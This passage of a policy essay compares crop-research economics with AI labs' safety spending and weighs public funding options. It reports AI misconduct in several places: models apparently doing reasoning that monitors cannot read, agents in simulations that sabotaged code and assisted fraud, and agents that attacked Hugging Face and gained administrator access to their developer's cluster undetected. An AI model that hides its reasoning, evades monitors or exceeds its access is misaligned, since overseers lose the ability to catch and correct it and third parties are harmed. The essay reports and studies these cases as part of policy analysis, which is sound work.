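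Most of this work concerns agents that a single lab runs. Labs have less reason to pay alone for research on agents from different firms, and Google DeepMind has looked for partners. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which describes the same funding call, points to new risks from agents that different parties deploy on shared infrastructure. The work by Tomašev and colleagues is an exception because a lab paid for it and anyone can use it, but only a partial one because proposing a framework costs much less than building and testing it.

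The prediction that labs would neglect multi-agent safety was therefore about half right. Labs do more of this work than they did, mostly on their own agents, but the field is still small, with 45 of the 2,328 safety papers at conferences, or about 2%. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three labs took part in roughly a tenth of them at most. Researchers elsewhere wrote the rest and evidently neglected multi-agent safety too, so commercial incentives can't be the only cause.

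### Safety by design

Labs still do very little research on safety by design, which in the 2024 study covers mathematical guarantees, the theory of agency, and AI modeled closely on the human brain. None of the 56 entries on Anthropic's blog is mainly about any of these. Google DeepMind's 2025 proof about agents and their models of the world is one of a few exceptions.

This forecast has held up best, and it depends most on delay and distance from a product. It fits what crop companies did, but public plant breeders worked heavily on the early stages that companies avoided, and university researchers have not done the same in AI. Only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers deal with the theory of agency. Some university researchers may think the approach is unlikely to succeed, and others may find such papers hard to publish at conferences that favor experiments. Both reasons could also apply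 inside labs, so the lack of lab papers is only moderate evidence that commercial incentives are the cause.

### Areas that were expected to grow

Delaney and colleagues expected labs to do more research on honest AI because customers want reliable answers. Some of this research examines the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers can read that text for signs of cheating or deception, as long as the model really does its reasoning there.

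OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies how different stages of development affect this kind of monitoring. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that had learned to predict text more accurately were better at reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

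That is an unwelcome finding for a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning to keep them safe. OpenAI had helped others study the problem. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the datasets the company uses to test how well such monitoring works, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Rivals can use these for free, so a strict reading of the crop evidence would not have predicted the release. OpenAI may still benefit, because any improvement outsiders make also helps it monitor its own models.

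OpenAI also had less to lose by publishing in November because the problem was already public. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped write a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes, and he also co-wrote the November study. OpenAI was funding good research on the problem while releasing a model that seemed to have it. A lab can fund safety research without acting on it, and a count of papers reflects only the funding.

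The other forecasts of growth also look right. Anthropic has published work on control. It has also published several studies of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or confine it to a part that developers can switch off, which serves the same purpose as unlearning. Anthropic (2026) used simulations to test for harmful conduct by autonomous agents, with models from six developers, including its own. Some of the models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Delaney and colleagues had expected labs to take more interest in power-seeking once models could behave in such ways.

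Another prediction was that AI systems would do more of the safety research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The company has since released free software that lets AI agents look for ways to make a model better aligned. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that nobody had tested whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

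Growth was fairly easy to predict, though. The three conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, so almost any area was likely to get more attention. It was harder to predict that labs would leave a subject alone while the field doubled, and only one of the three forecasts of that kind was clearly right.

### Safety's share of lab research

Labs could publish more on every safety topic and still devote a smaller share of their effort to safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate that share from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to classify each item by its title as safety research or not, then fitted a trend line for each company. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded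 that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

One reader of the version that Finke posted to a forum pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. That blog has 37 entries for 2025 alone, compared with 86 Anthropic posts in Finke's whole sample, so the omission could explain much of the apparent decline. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog's posts. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. The same reader thought public data could not answer the question at all, because labs publish very little of their research on making leading models more capable.

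A lab's published output can also rise because its staff have somewhere new to publish. When OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research, a member of its alignment team wrote that the company did more safety research than they had expected before joining (Bashkansky, in *Announcing*). Much of it had been too short or informal for the main blog. A count of OpenAI's papers before and after the new blog opened would show an increase even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

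Safety appears to be a much smaller share of labs' work when measured by staff than by publications. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on making AI safe and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She compared the investment in their jobs to a rounding error beside the money spent on making models more powerful. The gap between staff and publications is to be expected if labs publish much of their safety research and keep most of their other research secret. Job titles may also fail to identify engineers who reduce errors or block attacks as part of building a product, which is the safety work that labs have most reason to fund.

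### Why some labs do more than sales would justify

Labs treat safety differently even though they sell similar products to similar customers, which suggests that sales aren't all that matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades on safety, while other companies did considerably better. Finke considers the index a much better measure than the publication count.

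The founders' values are one likely reason. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that all three labs in their study were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks. They left values out because it was unclear which kinds of research those values would favor, and because companies may care more about profit as the stakes grow. Leaving values out probably contributed to their mistake about test models, which appeal to people who worry about deceptive AI.

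Public statements are poor evidence of a lab's values, because a lab can benefit from looking responsible. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced the team that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people. Pachocki writes that the team thought about how to alert others rather than about products. The essay calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. It may well be sincere, but a company that only wanted a good reputation could publish the same essay.

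Hiring gives labs a commercial reason to do research that customers never notice. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability research attracts technical staff, and Anthropic's alignment blog includes a hiring notice. When OpenAI's alignment blog opened, a Google DeepMind researcher commented that the main value of such a site is to attach the company's brand to the work. A lab that recruits this way captures some of the value of research it gives away, so s is higher than an estimate based on sales alone. The lab also has a reason to choose topics that researchers find exciting. Seed companies hire scientists too, but few plant breeders enter the field because they worry about what companies in their industry might do, as some AI safety researchers do.

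Regulation gives labs a reason to evaluate their models, since European law requires developers to test the most powerful ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that labs may then favor easy tests. Regulation also doesn't seem to be enough to make a company careful. The Future of Life Institute points out that the European Union leads in AI safety regulation, yet the EU's top AI company, Mistral, came last in the index.

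The clearest change in a lab's behavior followed an accident. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company says the cost and delay to its research were significant. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company was also a victim. Seed companies likewise stopped using Texas cytoplasm only after the blight of 1970.

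The problem was partly a lack of research, but OpenAI had also not made sure that everyone used the research it had paid for. It already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the evaluations in which the attack began. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled the first security incident in July.

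A lab's own exposure to disaster could lead it to spend heavily on safety even if no customer cared, but still much less than the risk to the world would justify. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy it and cost the world $50 trillion. A project that cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $500 million to the lab's owners and $50 billion to the world. The lab would pay $100 million for it. But it would turn down a further project that cost $100 million and was worth $5 billion to the world, because its owners' share would be only $50 million.

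### Where AI differs from crops

Most of the value of better seed goes to the farmers who buy it, but safer AI also protects many people who aren't the lab's customers. Suppose a safety method would prevent $1 billion of harm, but only $50 million of it to customers. If the lab can charge customers 30% of what the method is worth to them, it earns $15 million, so it won't spend $20 million on the method. A seed company that collected 30% of a $1 billion benefit to its customers would earn $300 million. This makes underfunding worse in AI than the crop evidence suggests, especially for research on misuse and on harms spread over many people. The difference is one of degree, because Bt maize also helped many growers who never bought it. Lawsuits and regulation can narrow the difference by making a lab pay for harm to strangers, if somebody can trace the harm to its model.

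The small number of leading labs should reduce neglect. If a finding is worth $20 million to an industry of five equal labs, each gains $4 million, so any of them could profitably fund a $3 million project alone. In an industry of 100 equal seed companies, each would gain $200,000, so none would fund it alone. Concentration may help explain why labs give away tools for testing models, but it should only reduce neglect of research that benefits the labs themselves. A few companies now sell most American maize seed, yet private firms still do little general agronomy because most of the benefit goes to farmers. So concentration among labs should help research that makes models easier to monitor more than research on how schools should use chatbots.

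Public institutions could breed wheat when companies would not, but no university can train a leading AI model. Neglect by AI labs therefore does more harm, since outsiders can't easily make up for it. This doesn't give labs a reason to do less, and they may even do more, because they can't wait for public researchers to do the work for them, as seed companies could. How easily outsiders can fill the gaps varies by subject. Delaney and colleagues think universities are well suited to interpretability, which doesn't need the largest models, and outsiders have written most of the conference papers on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the 2024 study that research outside labs looked competitive with research inside them. But labs can use the best models as research assistants, often before anyone else can. If AI does more of the work, outsiders may fall behind even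 in subjects they can study today.

Economists have studied crop companies over decades of ordinary business, while the evidence on AI labs covers only a few years in which investors have supplied enormous sums. A lab with plenty of money can afford research that its managers believe in but that earns nothing. If funding becomes scarce, labs may behave more like crop companies than they do now.

The table compares the predictions from crop research with what labs have done.

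| Kind of research | Predicted neglect | Observed neglect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Low, because it improves the product | Low: the largest group in the 2024 count | Fairly strong |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | Low where customers notice | Low, and labs may publish only part of it | Moderate |
| Interpretability | High for basic science, lower for work on a lab's own models | Low | Moderate; Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of it |
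| Readable and honest reasoning | Fairly low, but labs may hide bad results | Low; OpenAI published an unwelcome finding | Moderate |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Unclear from crops; high in the 2024 forecast | Low, at least at Anthropic | Fairly strong that the 2024 forecast was wrong |
| Safety of one lab's own groups of agents | Fairly low | High until 2024, falling since | Moderate |
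| Safety among different firms' agents | High | High; Google DeepMind shares the cost with others | Weak to moderate |
| Safety by design and theory | High | High, in universities too | Moderate on neglect, weak on its cause |
| Harms to speakers of small languages | High | High in public datasets | Weak to moderate, since labs may hold better data |
| How people use AI after release | High | High in published papers | Weak, since labs keep usage records private |
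| Comparisons with rivals and harm to users | High, especially for publication | Mixed; some labs have published both | Weak, since studies that labs never start leave no trace |

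## What public money could pay for, and how

A grant achieves little if it crowds out private spending by replacing money a lab would have spent on the same research anyway. The additionality of public funding is the amount of research that exists only because the public paid for it.

Public money can do more good when spent on less productive research, if labs cut their own spending on that research by less in response. As an invented example, suppose a government has $10 million for safety research. Each dollar spent on reducing needless refusals is worth $5 to society, and each dollar spent on studying how rival firms' agents interact is worth $2. If labs cut their own spending on refusals by 80 cents for each public dollar, the government adds only $2 million of research, worth $10 million. If they cut their spending on agent interactions by only 10 cents per public dollar, the government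 adds $9 million of research, worth $18 million. Labs might spend what they save on other safety work, but a government can't count on it.

### Crowding out in crop research

Public research can encourage private research or displace it. Companies may spend more on wheat research after a public discovery about wheat genetics, because they can build on it. They may spend less if a public wheat variety competes with theirs and lowers the price they can charge.

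Fuglie and Walker compared 84 crops and found no general crowding out, although some may occur in applied breeding. Fuglie, Clancy and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *Research, Productivity, and Output Growth in U.S. Agriculture*. Crops with more public basic research and genetic enhancement had more private breeders working on finished varieties, after allowing for market size and other factors, while crops with more public breeders working on finished varieties had fewer.

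Other studies in their review used different data and broadly agree. In the United States from 1970 to 2009, unexpected increases in public spending on crop research led to increases in private spending. When private spending on applied crop research rose, public spending on it fell, apparently because public institutions left work that companies had taken up. Two further studies found that a 1% increase in public life science research was associated with a 0.65% to 0.69% increase in private agricultural research. One of them looked at applied public research separately and found no significant relationship. Stavroula Malla and Richard Gray reported in 2005 that public basic research on Canadian canola encouraged private research, while public applied research displaced it.

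These are mostly correlations. A scientific breakthrough could raise public and private spending together, even if neither affected the other. The pattern is still plausible, because companies have little reason to cut their own spending when public money pays for early research they weren't doing.

Applied research can be a good use of public money when companies would not otherwise do it, because there is then no private research to crowd out. Seed companies do very little work on crop rotation, so a public trial of growing peas before wheat displaces almost nothing. In AI, the risk of crowding out private research is greatest when governments pay to make chatbots more accurate or harder to hijack, which labs already do for their customers.

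Public money can also displace other public money. Kingwell (2005), in *Institutional Change and Plant Variety Provision in Australia*, writes that politicians in the 1980s and 1990s saw that national research funds, which came partly from a levy on growers, were increasing. They thought these funds could keep plant breeding going while they moved state money to other priorities. A new AI safety fund could likewise let a university or donor spend its own money elsewhere.

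Governments don't always fund the research that labs neglect. Politics helped steer public plant breeding, and it can steer AI research too. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Labs and governments may neglect some of the same harms to users, labs because those users bring in little money and governments because the harms are politically awkward.

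### How funders test for additionality

Some public funders already ask whether research would happen without them. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention." According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose research that would not otherwise happen. But applicants have a strong incentive to claim this, and funders can rarely check whether it is true.

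ARIA did act on its own test in 2025, when it cancelled a planned £18 million award to a nonprofit to develop machine learning for Safeguarded AI, its program on mathematically guaranteed safety. Several teams were already preparing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple says that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the program needed would arrive soon without ARIA's money.

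The program instead put more effort into mathematical tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it. ARIA will give these tools away, and Dalrymple hopes labs will use them to train models that can prove the code they write is correct. Such models could make software safer, but the free tools would also help labs improve their products. A funder that wants to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise has to ask whether labs would have built such tools themselves.

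### Open grants

In an open grant program, researchers propose projects and a funder chooses among them. This suits early research, where the funder can't know which idea will work.

American agricultural research gives a reason not to rely on grants alone. Some federal money goes to state experiment stations by formula, and some goes to scientists who win competitive grants. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson estimated in 2006 that formula money did more for farm productivity, and that moving money from the formula to competitive grants would lower productivity. A station with a steady income can work on a local problem for decades, while a grant usually lasts a few years.

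The best-known AI version is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. Many people evidently want to do this research, though the number of applications doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were good.

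One of the 60 projects shows how hard it is to separate neglected research from commercial research. Physicists at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which might help developers steer a model toward safer behavior. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster. A lab would fund work on faster training, but it has less reason to fund work on predictability that doesn't improve the product.

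The project's funding has been less steady than a research station's. In February 2026 the institute announced that it would open applications for a second round that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need ten years to develop a theory can't rely on a fund that may skip a year.

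### Public institutes and collections

Public institutes can do the long, repetitive work that grants support badly. The CGIAR centers, for example, are international institutes that breed crops and study farming for poor countries. Governments and foundations created the group in 1971, building on institutes such as the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. The centers have produced varieties of wheat, rice, maize, cassava and other crops, and keep large seed collections. Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and Xudong Rao estimated in 2020 that the benefits of CGIAR research had been about ten times its cost.

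One of CGIAR's successes was controlling the cassava mealybug, a South American insect that spread through Africa in the 1970s and destroyed much of the cassava crop. Scientists at the CGIAR center in Nigeria helped find a tiny wasp in Paraguay that lays its eggs in the mealybug, and began releasing it in 1981. The wasp then spread by itself, and farmers paid nothing. No company could have charged for it, and most of the farmers were too poor to be attractive customers.

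An AI institute of this kind could maintain test questions written by native speakers of many languages, a library of deliberately misaligned test models, and records of incidents in hospitals and schools. All three need constant upkeep because test questions leak into training data, new models make old test models less useful, and someone has to read the incident reports.

CGIAR also shows how such institutes can decline. Donors have often preferred to pay for particular projects rather than upkeep, because they can point to a project's results. The United States was one of the largest donors until it dismantled its foreign aid agency in 2025. An AI institute that depended on one government could also lose its funding, so several governments should share the cost and each should commit money for many years.

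### A levy that government matches

Australian grain growers solve part of the free-rider problem by funding research together. They pay the Grains Research and Development Corporation a levy of about 1% of the value of most crops as they leave the farm, according to Grain Central. The national government matches the levy up to 0.5% of the three-year average value of the industry's output. The corporation expected A$190.36 million from levies and A$109.36 million from the government in 2025–26. Other farm industries have similar arrangements. Farmers of all kinds contributed up to A$573.2 million in 2023–24, according to AFDJ's *Grower levies of $573.2 million form part of $1.3 billion* (2025).

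The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, reviewed the system in 2011. Its report, *Rural research and development corporations*, credits the system with keeping public money out of research of little practical value and getting results to farmers faster. But the commission thought the government was paying too much for research that growers had good financial reasons to fund alone, and too little for research on broader rural needs. It also pointed out that matching gave growers no reason to increase their levy.

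The last problem is that once the government's contribution reaches its cap, growers get no more public money for raising their levy. Suppose an industry produces crops worth $10 billion a year. A 1% levy raises $100 million and the government adds $50 million, the most it will pay. If growers raise the levy to 1.1%, they contribute another $10 million and the government adds nothing. The commission proposed cutting the cap to 0.25% of crop value and adding 20 cents for every levy dollar above that. The government would then pay $40 million at first, and $2 million more if growers raised the levy to 1.1%. The Australian Government's *Preliminary response* sets out this proposal, and the government's *Ministerial statement* rejects the lower cap because of the value of research to rural industries. A government may find it hard to take away a subsidy once an industry has it, even where the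 subsidy adds little research.

A levy on labs could work in a similar way. Suppose five labs of equal size together sell $200 billion of AI services a year. A levy of 0.01% on these sales would raise $20 million a year, and 0.1% would raise $200 million. The table shows how the labs would vote on three invented projects that cost $10 million each, if they cared only about their own gains.

| Project | Value to the five labs | Value to everyone else | Labs pay it all | Government pays half |
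|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to detect deceptive behavior in models | $20 million | $30 million | Gain $10 million: yes | Gain $15 million: yes |
| Tests of how rival firms' agents interact | $7 million | $60 million | Lose $3 million: no | Gain $2 million: yes |
| Studies of which school lessons go better without chatbots | $1 million | $60 million | Lose $9 million: no | Lose $4 million: no |

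No lab would fund the first project alone, but all five would vote for a levy to pay for it, so matching the levy would waste $5 million of public money. The commission makes the same complaint about Australia. Matching changes the outcome only for the second project, where $5 million from the government leads to research worth $67 million. The labs would reject the third project even if the government paid half, so the government would have to pay for all of it or give the votes to someone else.

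Who pays matters too. In Australia and western Canada, growers rather than seed companies pay the levy, and growers benefit from agronomy. In AI, the hospitals, schools and banks that use models are like the growers. A small levy on hospitals' AI spending could pay for studies of which parts of an AI-written summary nurses need to check. Hospitals, unlike labs, would have a reason to vote for that.

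The closest thing AI has to a voluntary levy is the AI Safety Fund, which leading labs and philanthropists set up in late 2023. It has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and its grants include tests of AI agents' hacking skills and a University of Toronto study of how sanctions work in groups of agents. But a lab can leave a voluntary fund and still read the results. South Australia compromises by requiring grain growers to pay 0.12% of what their grain sells for, on top of the national levy, but letting them ask for a refund, according to PIRSA's *Grain Industry Research Development Fund Annual Reports 2024 25*. The right to a refund puts pressure on the fund to be useful, but an AI fund with only five large payers could be left with too little money to operate if two of them asked for refunds.

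A levy would also need rules to stop labs from steering public money toward themselves. Kingwell warns of funder capture, in which private contributors use a small payment to direct a larger public one. Setting the levy by law would reduce the antitrust risk, and the law could give most board seats to people who don't work for labs. Deciding what to tax would be harder, because a lab that gives away a model's weights may have few sales, and a foreign lab may have no office in the country.

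### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize lets a funder pay only for success. The Royal Agricultural Society of England began awarding medals and money for farm implements at its annual shows in 1839. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of these awards and found that prizes attracted more entries and more patents. Medals had a larger effect than cash, probably because they helped makers sell machines.

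A prize works only if judges can recognize success. For some safety research, they could do this using deliberately misaligned models, which labs now build. A public institute could train a model to have a hidden goal, then pay the first team to find it using a method that works on several such models. The institute would already know the goal, so it could check the answer with little dispute. Nobody could judge a theory of correctable agents this way, and a team is unlikely to work on one for 15 years in the hope of a prize.

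A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for each unit of something useful. In Nigeria, a donor program called AgResults paid firms $18.75 for each ton of maize that farmers had treated with Aflasafe, a harmless fungus that displaces the related fungi that poison grain. Public scientists had already developed Aflasafe, and the payments gave firms a reason to teach small farmers to use it and to buy their maize.

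Governments could use the same approach for small languages. Suppose that, as with the earlier minor crop, making a model safe in Hausa costs $10 million and is worth $20 million to users, but a lab can collect only $6 million. If a government promised $5 million to any lab whose model passed an independent test by native speakers, a lab would gain $1 million, and society would still be $10 million better off. The government would pay nothing if no model passed. But if models were about to become safe in Hausa anyway, the $5 million would be wasted, so the government should set the standard well above what current models can do.

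### Compulsory insurance

Insurers can pay for safety research because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. American fire insurers supported the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still pay for its crash tests.

Suppose insurers expect to pay $1 billion a year in claims for harm caused by AI systems, and a $20 million research program would cut claims by 5%, or $50 million a year. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $10 million in the first year, half the cost of the program, and competition would soon force it to pass much of its later savings on to customers. But insurers as a group would gain from paying for the research. A law that required labs to carry insurance would create a market large enough for insurers to share such costs,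 and could also require insurers to contribute to a joint research fund.

Crop insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2008 the US government's crop insurance program began offering cheaper cover to farmers in some states who planted certain genetically modified maize from Monsanto. The maize seemed to reduce risk, but the discount relied heavily on Monsanto's own trials. Insurance can also make people less careful. Francis Annan and Wolfram Schlenker found in 2015 that extreme heat reduced maize and soybean yields more where a larger share of the crop was insured. Taxpayers pay well over half of American farmers' premiums, so farmers don't bear the full cost of their risk.

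AI insurers would have little past data to set prices with. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Every policy also has a limit, and an insurer gains nothing from preventing losses above that limit. Compulsory insurance would therefore support research on frequent, traceable harms, such as agents that delete a customer's files, but do little for research on catastrophes.

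### What governments pay for now

Britain has the largest set of public programs whose budgets and subjects are easy to find. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million for the program of the same name. A second ARIA program, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The table compares the British programs with the work that labs seem most likely to neglect.

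| Program | Money | Main subjects | Gap it could help to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science applied to alignment | Theory and other early research |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Tools for machine-checked proofs, now mostly for secure software | Safety by design |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Secure dealings between agents, and related theory | Safety among different firms' agents |
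| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 20 projects | AI in finance, health care, energy and other systems | How people use AI after release |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 per project | Misuse, safeguards and failures in infrastructure | Partly use after release; labs already work on safeguards |

The first three total about £136 million over several years, and all address gaps that the crop evidence predicts. None of the five focuses mainly on harm to people who use chatbots heavily or on safety in small languages. The institute compares models from different labs, but as part of its own work.

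Some of the £27 million is private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to a government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. This contradicts the prediction that labs won't pay for research that rivals can use, though the sum is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Supporting the project could also give the labs influence over it. Its seven-member advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, university researchers and the head of Redwood Research.

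Safeguarded AI has moved closer to the market since it began. Another of ARIA's lists of *Funded projects* includes its early grants, which went to researchers at Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and elsewhere for mathematical languages for describing the world and proving that a system is safe in it. One project was on the learning theory of AI safety. The current call is for teams that can build secure software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. Dalrymple gives shorter timelines as one reason for the change. Banks and power companies would pay for secure software, so private firms may do some of this work without ARIA, but they are less likely to pay for the theory.

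Scaling Trust more clearly adds to what labs would have funded themselves. Its teams are writing free software for secure transactions between agents, and ARIA will test their tools in a competition against attackers. Labs might have paid to secure their own agents' transactions, but they have less reason to give rivals the same protection.

Other governments spend less on such research, or publish less about it. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. The institute's research program is paying for projects by four Canadian researchers in the British-led Alignment Project, according to Amii (2026), an Alberta research institute. Australia's new AI safety institute has also joined the Alignment Project.

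In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning, partly with money from philanthropists. The US government's AI safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, tests models and helps develop standards, but funding outside research is not its main role. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on measuring dangers from general-purpose models, to help it enforce the EU's AI law. Singapore's AI safety institute grew out of a S$50 million center for research on digital trust. Singapore and Japan also took part in the joint tests in ten languages, one of the few public efforts on AI safety across languages.

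Most of these smaller programs favor testing, partly because governments need tests for their own regulation. Public tests can also provide credible comparisons between labs, which the labs can't provide themselves because people distrust a seller's comparison with its rivals. But if a government only repeats the tests for weapons and hacking that labs already run, it checks their results without producing new research.

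### What experts think is important and feasible

Labs may neglect a subject because it isn't worth studying. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). For tractability, they rated whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

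They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose areas they knew, so most areas received only a few ratings, and 29 received too few to rank. The table gives some of the results.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
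| Tests for help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Security among groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Better methods of evaluation | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. The results for hidden abilities and evaluation methods are more reliable because about 15 people rated each.

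The experts' views on groups of agents are useful because labs also have weak incentives to study them. Every part of the subject ranked in the top 30, and respondents thought $10 million could achieve a lot. Labs may also have weak incentives to look for hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may want to understate a model's abilities in order to meet regulatory standards, which gives them less reason to look for abilities that tests have missed.

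Traditional theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom of the survey, but the survey's definitions put slow research at a disadvantage because two years is too short for most theory to reduce any harm. Respondents thought some work was important but needed more time or money, including finding information that a model contains but leaves out of its answers (4.25 for importance, 3.25 for tractability) and protecting a model's weights from theft (4.50 and 3.25). The survey left out policy and the social effects of AI, so it can't show whether research on chatbots in schools deserves money.

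Respondents may also have favored their own subjects. About half of those who described themselves were academics, and 84% worked in AI or computing. Responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people had rated areas in which they hoped to win grants.

A high score doesn't show that public money is needed. Tests for help with weapons came second, but labs already have strong reasons to run them because they fear lawsuits and regulation. A funder could multiply each score by its estimate of the share of the research that would happen only with public money. With invented shares of 30% for weapons tests and 80% for testing groups of agents, the scores would become 6.1 and 14.7. Ratings from 1 to 5 are too crude to measure benefits, but the example shows how much this adjustment can change the order. O'Brien and colleagues still consider tests for dangerous abilities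 underfunded, though labs and several institutes already run them.

### Models and computing power

Crop research needed land, labor and seed, whereas safety research increasingly needs computing power and access to good models, because AI systems can now do much of the work of writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. A university team that might once have spent most of a £450,000 budget on wages may now learn more by employing fewer people and spending the rest on AI agents and the chips to run their experiments.

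Some funders have adapted by offering researchers computing power or credits. The Alignment Project provides cloud computing and credits to use commercial models, as well as money. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases its models' weights, is offering up to $50,000 in credits on its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidize access to leading models, for example through the National AI Research Resource, a US pilot that gives researchers computing power.

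Public money can pay for the use of a released model, or for chips to run one whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internals, retrain it and share exact results. This is enough for much research on interpretability, languages with few speakers and groups of agents. Grants cannot buy access to an unreleased model or the records of how a lab trained it. Scientists who wanted to test genetically modified maize had a similar problem, because the companies' licences restricted them more than the price of seed did.

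Governments could also require that access by law, as the EPA required refuges, or make it a condition of buying AI services from a lab. Either could do more for research on harm to users than a larger grant budget. Voluntary credits are easier to arrange, but the lab can withdraw them, so they are a poor basis for studies that might embarrass it.

AI assistance could also change which research depends on new public money. If agents make routine experiments very cheap, universities and nonprofits can fill some gaps without new programs. A funder should then pay for the work that stays expensive, which is large training runs, native speakers' judgments, and months-long studies of how chatbots affect people.

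### Where public money would add most

The ranking below favors research that seems valuable, that labs are unlikely to do on their own, and that a government has some practical way to support. The order is a matter of judgment, and neighboring items could easily swap places.

1. Safety among agents from different firms. No lab collects most of the benefit, and the experts rated the subject as both important and feasible. Governments could pay for open grants and a permanent public test site, then add a matched levy on labs once the tests prove useful. The money might go mainly to secure payments and other features that labs need for their own products. Tests on old or weak models could also miss how the newest agents behave.

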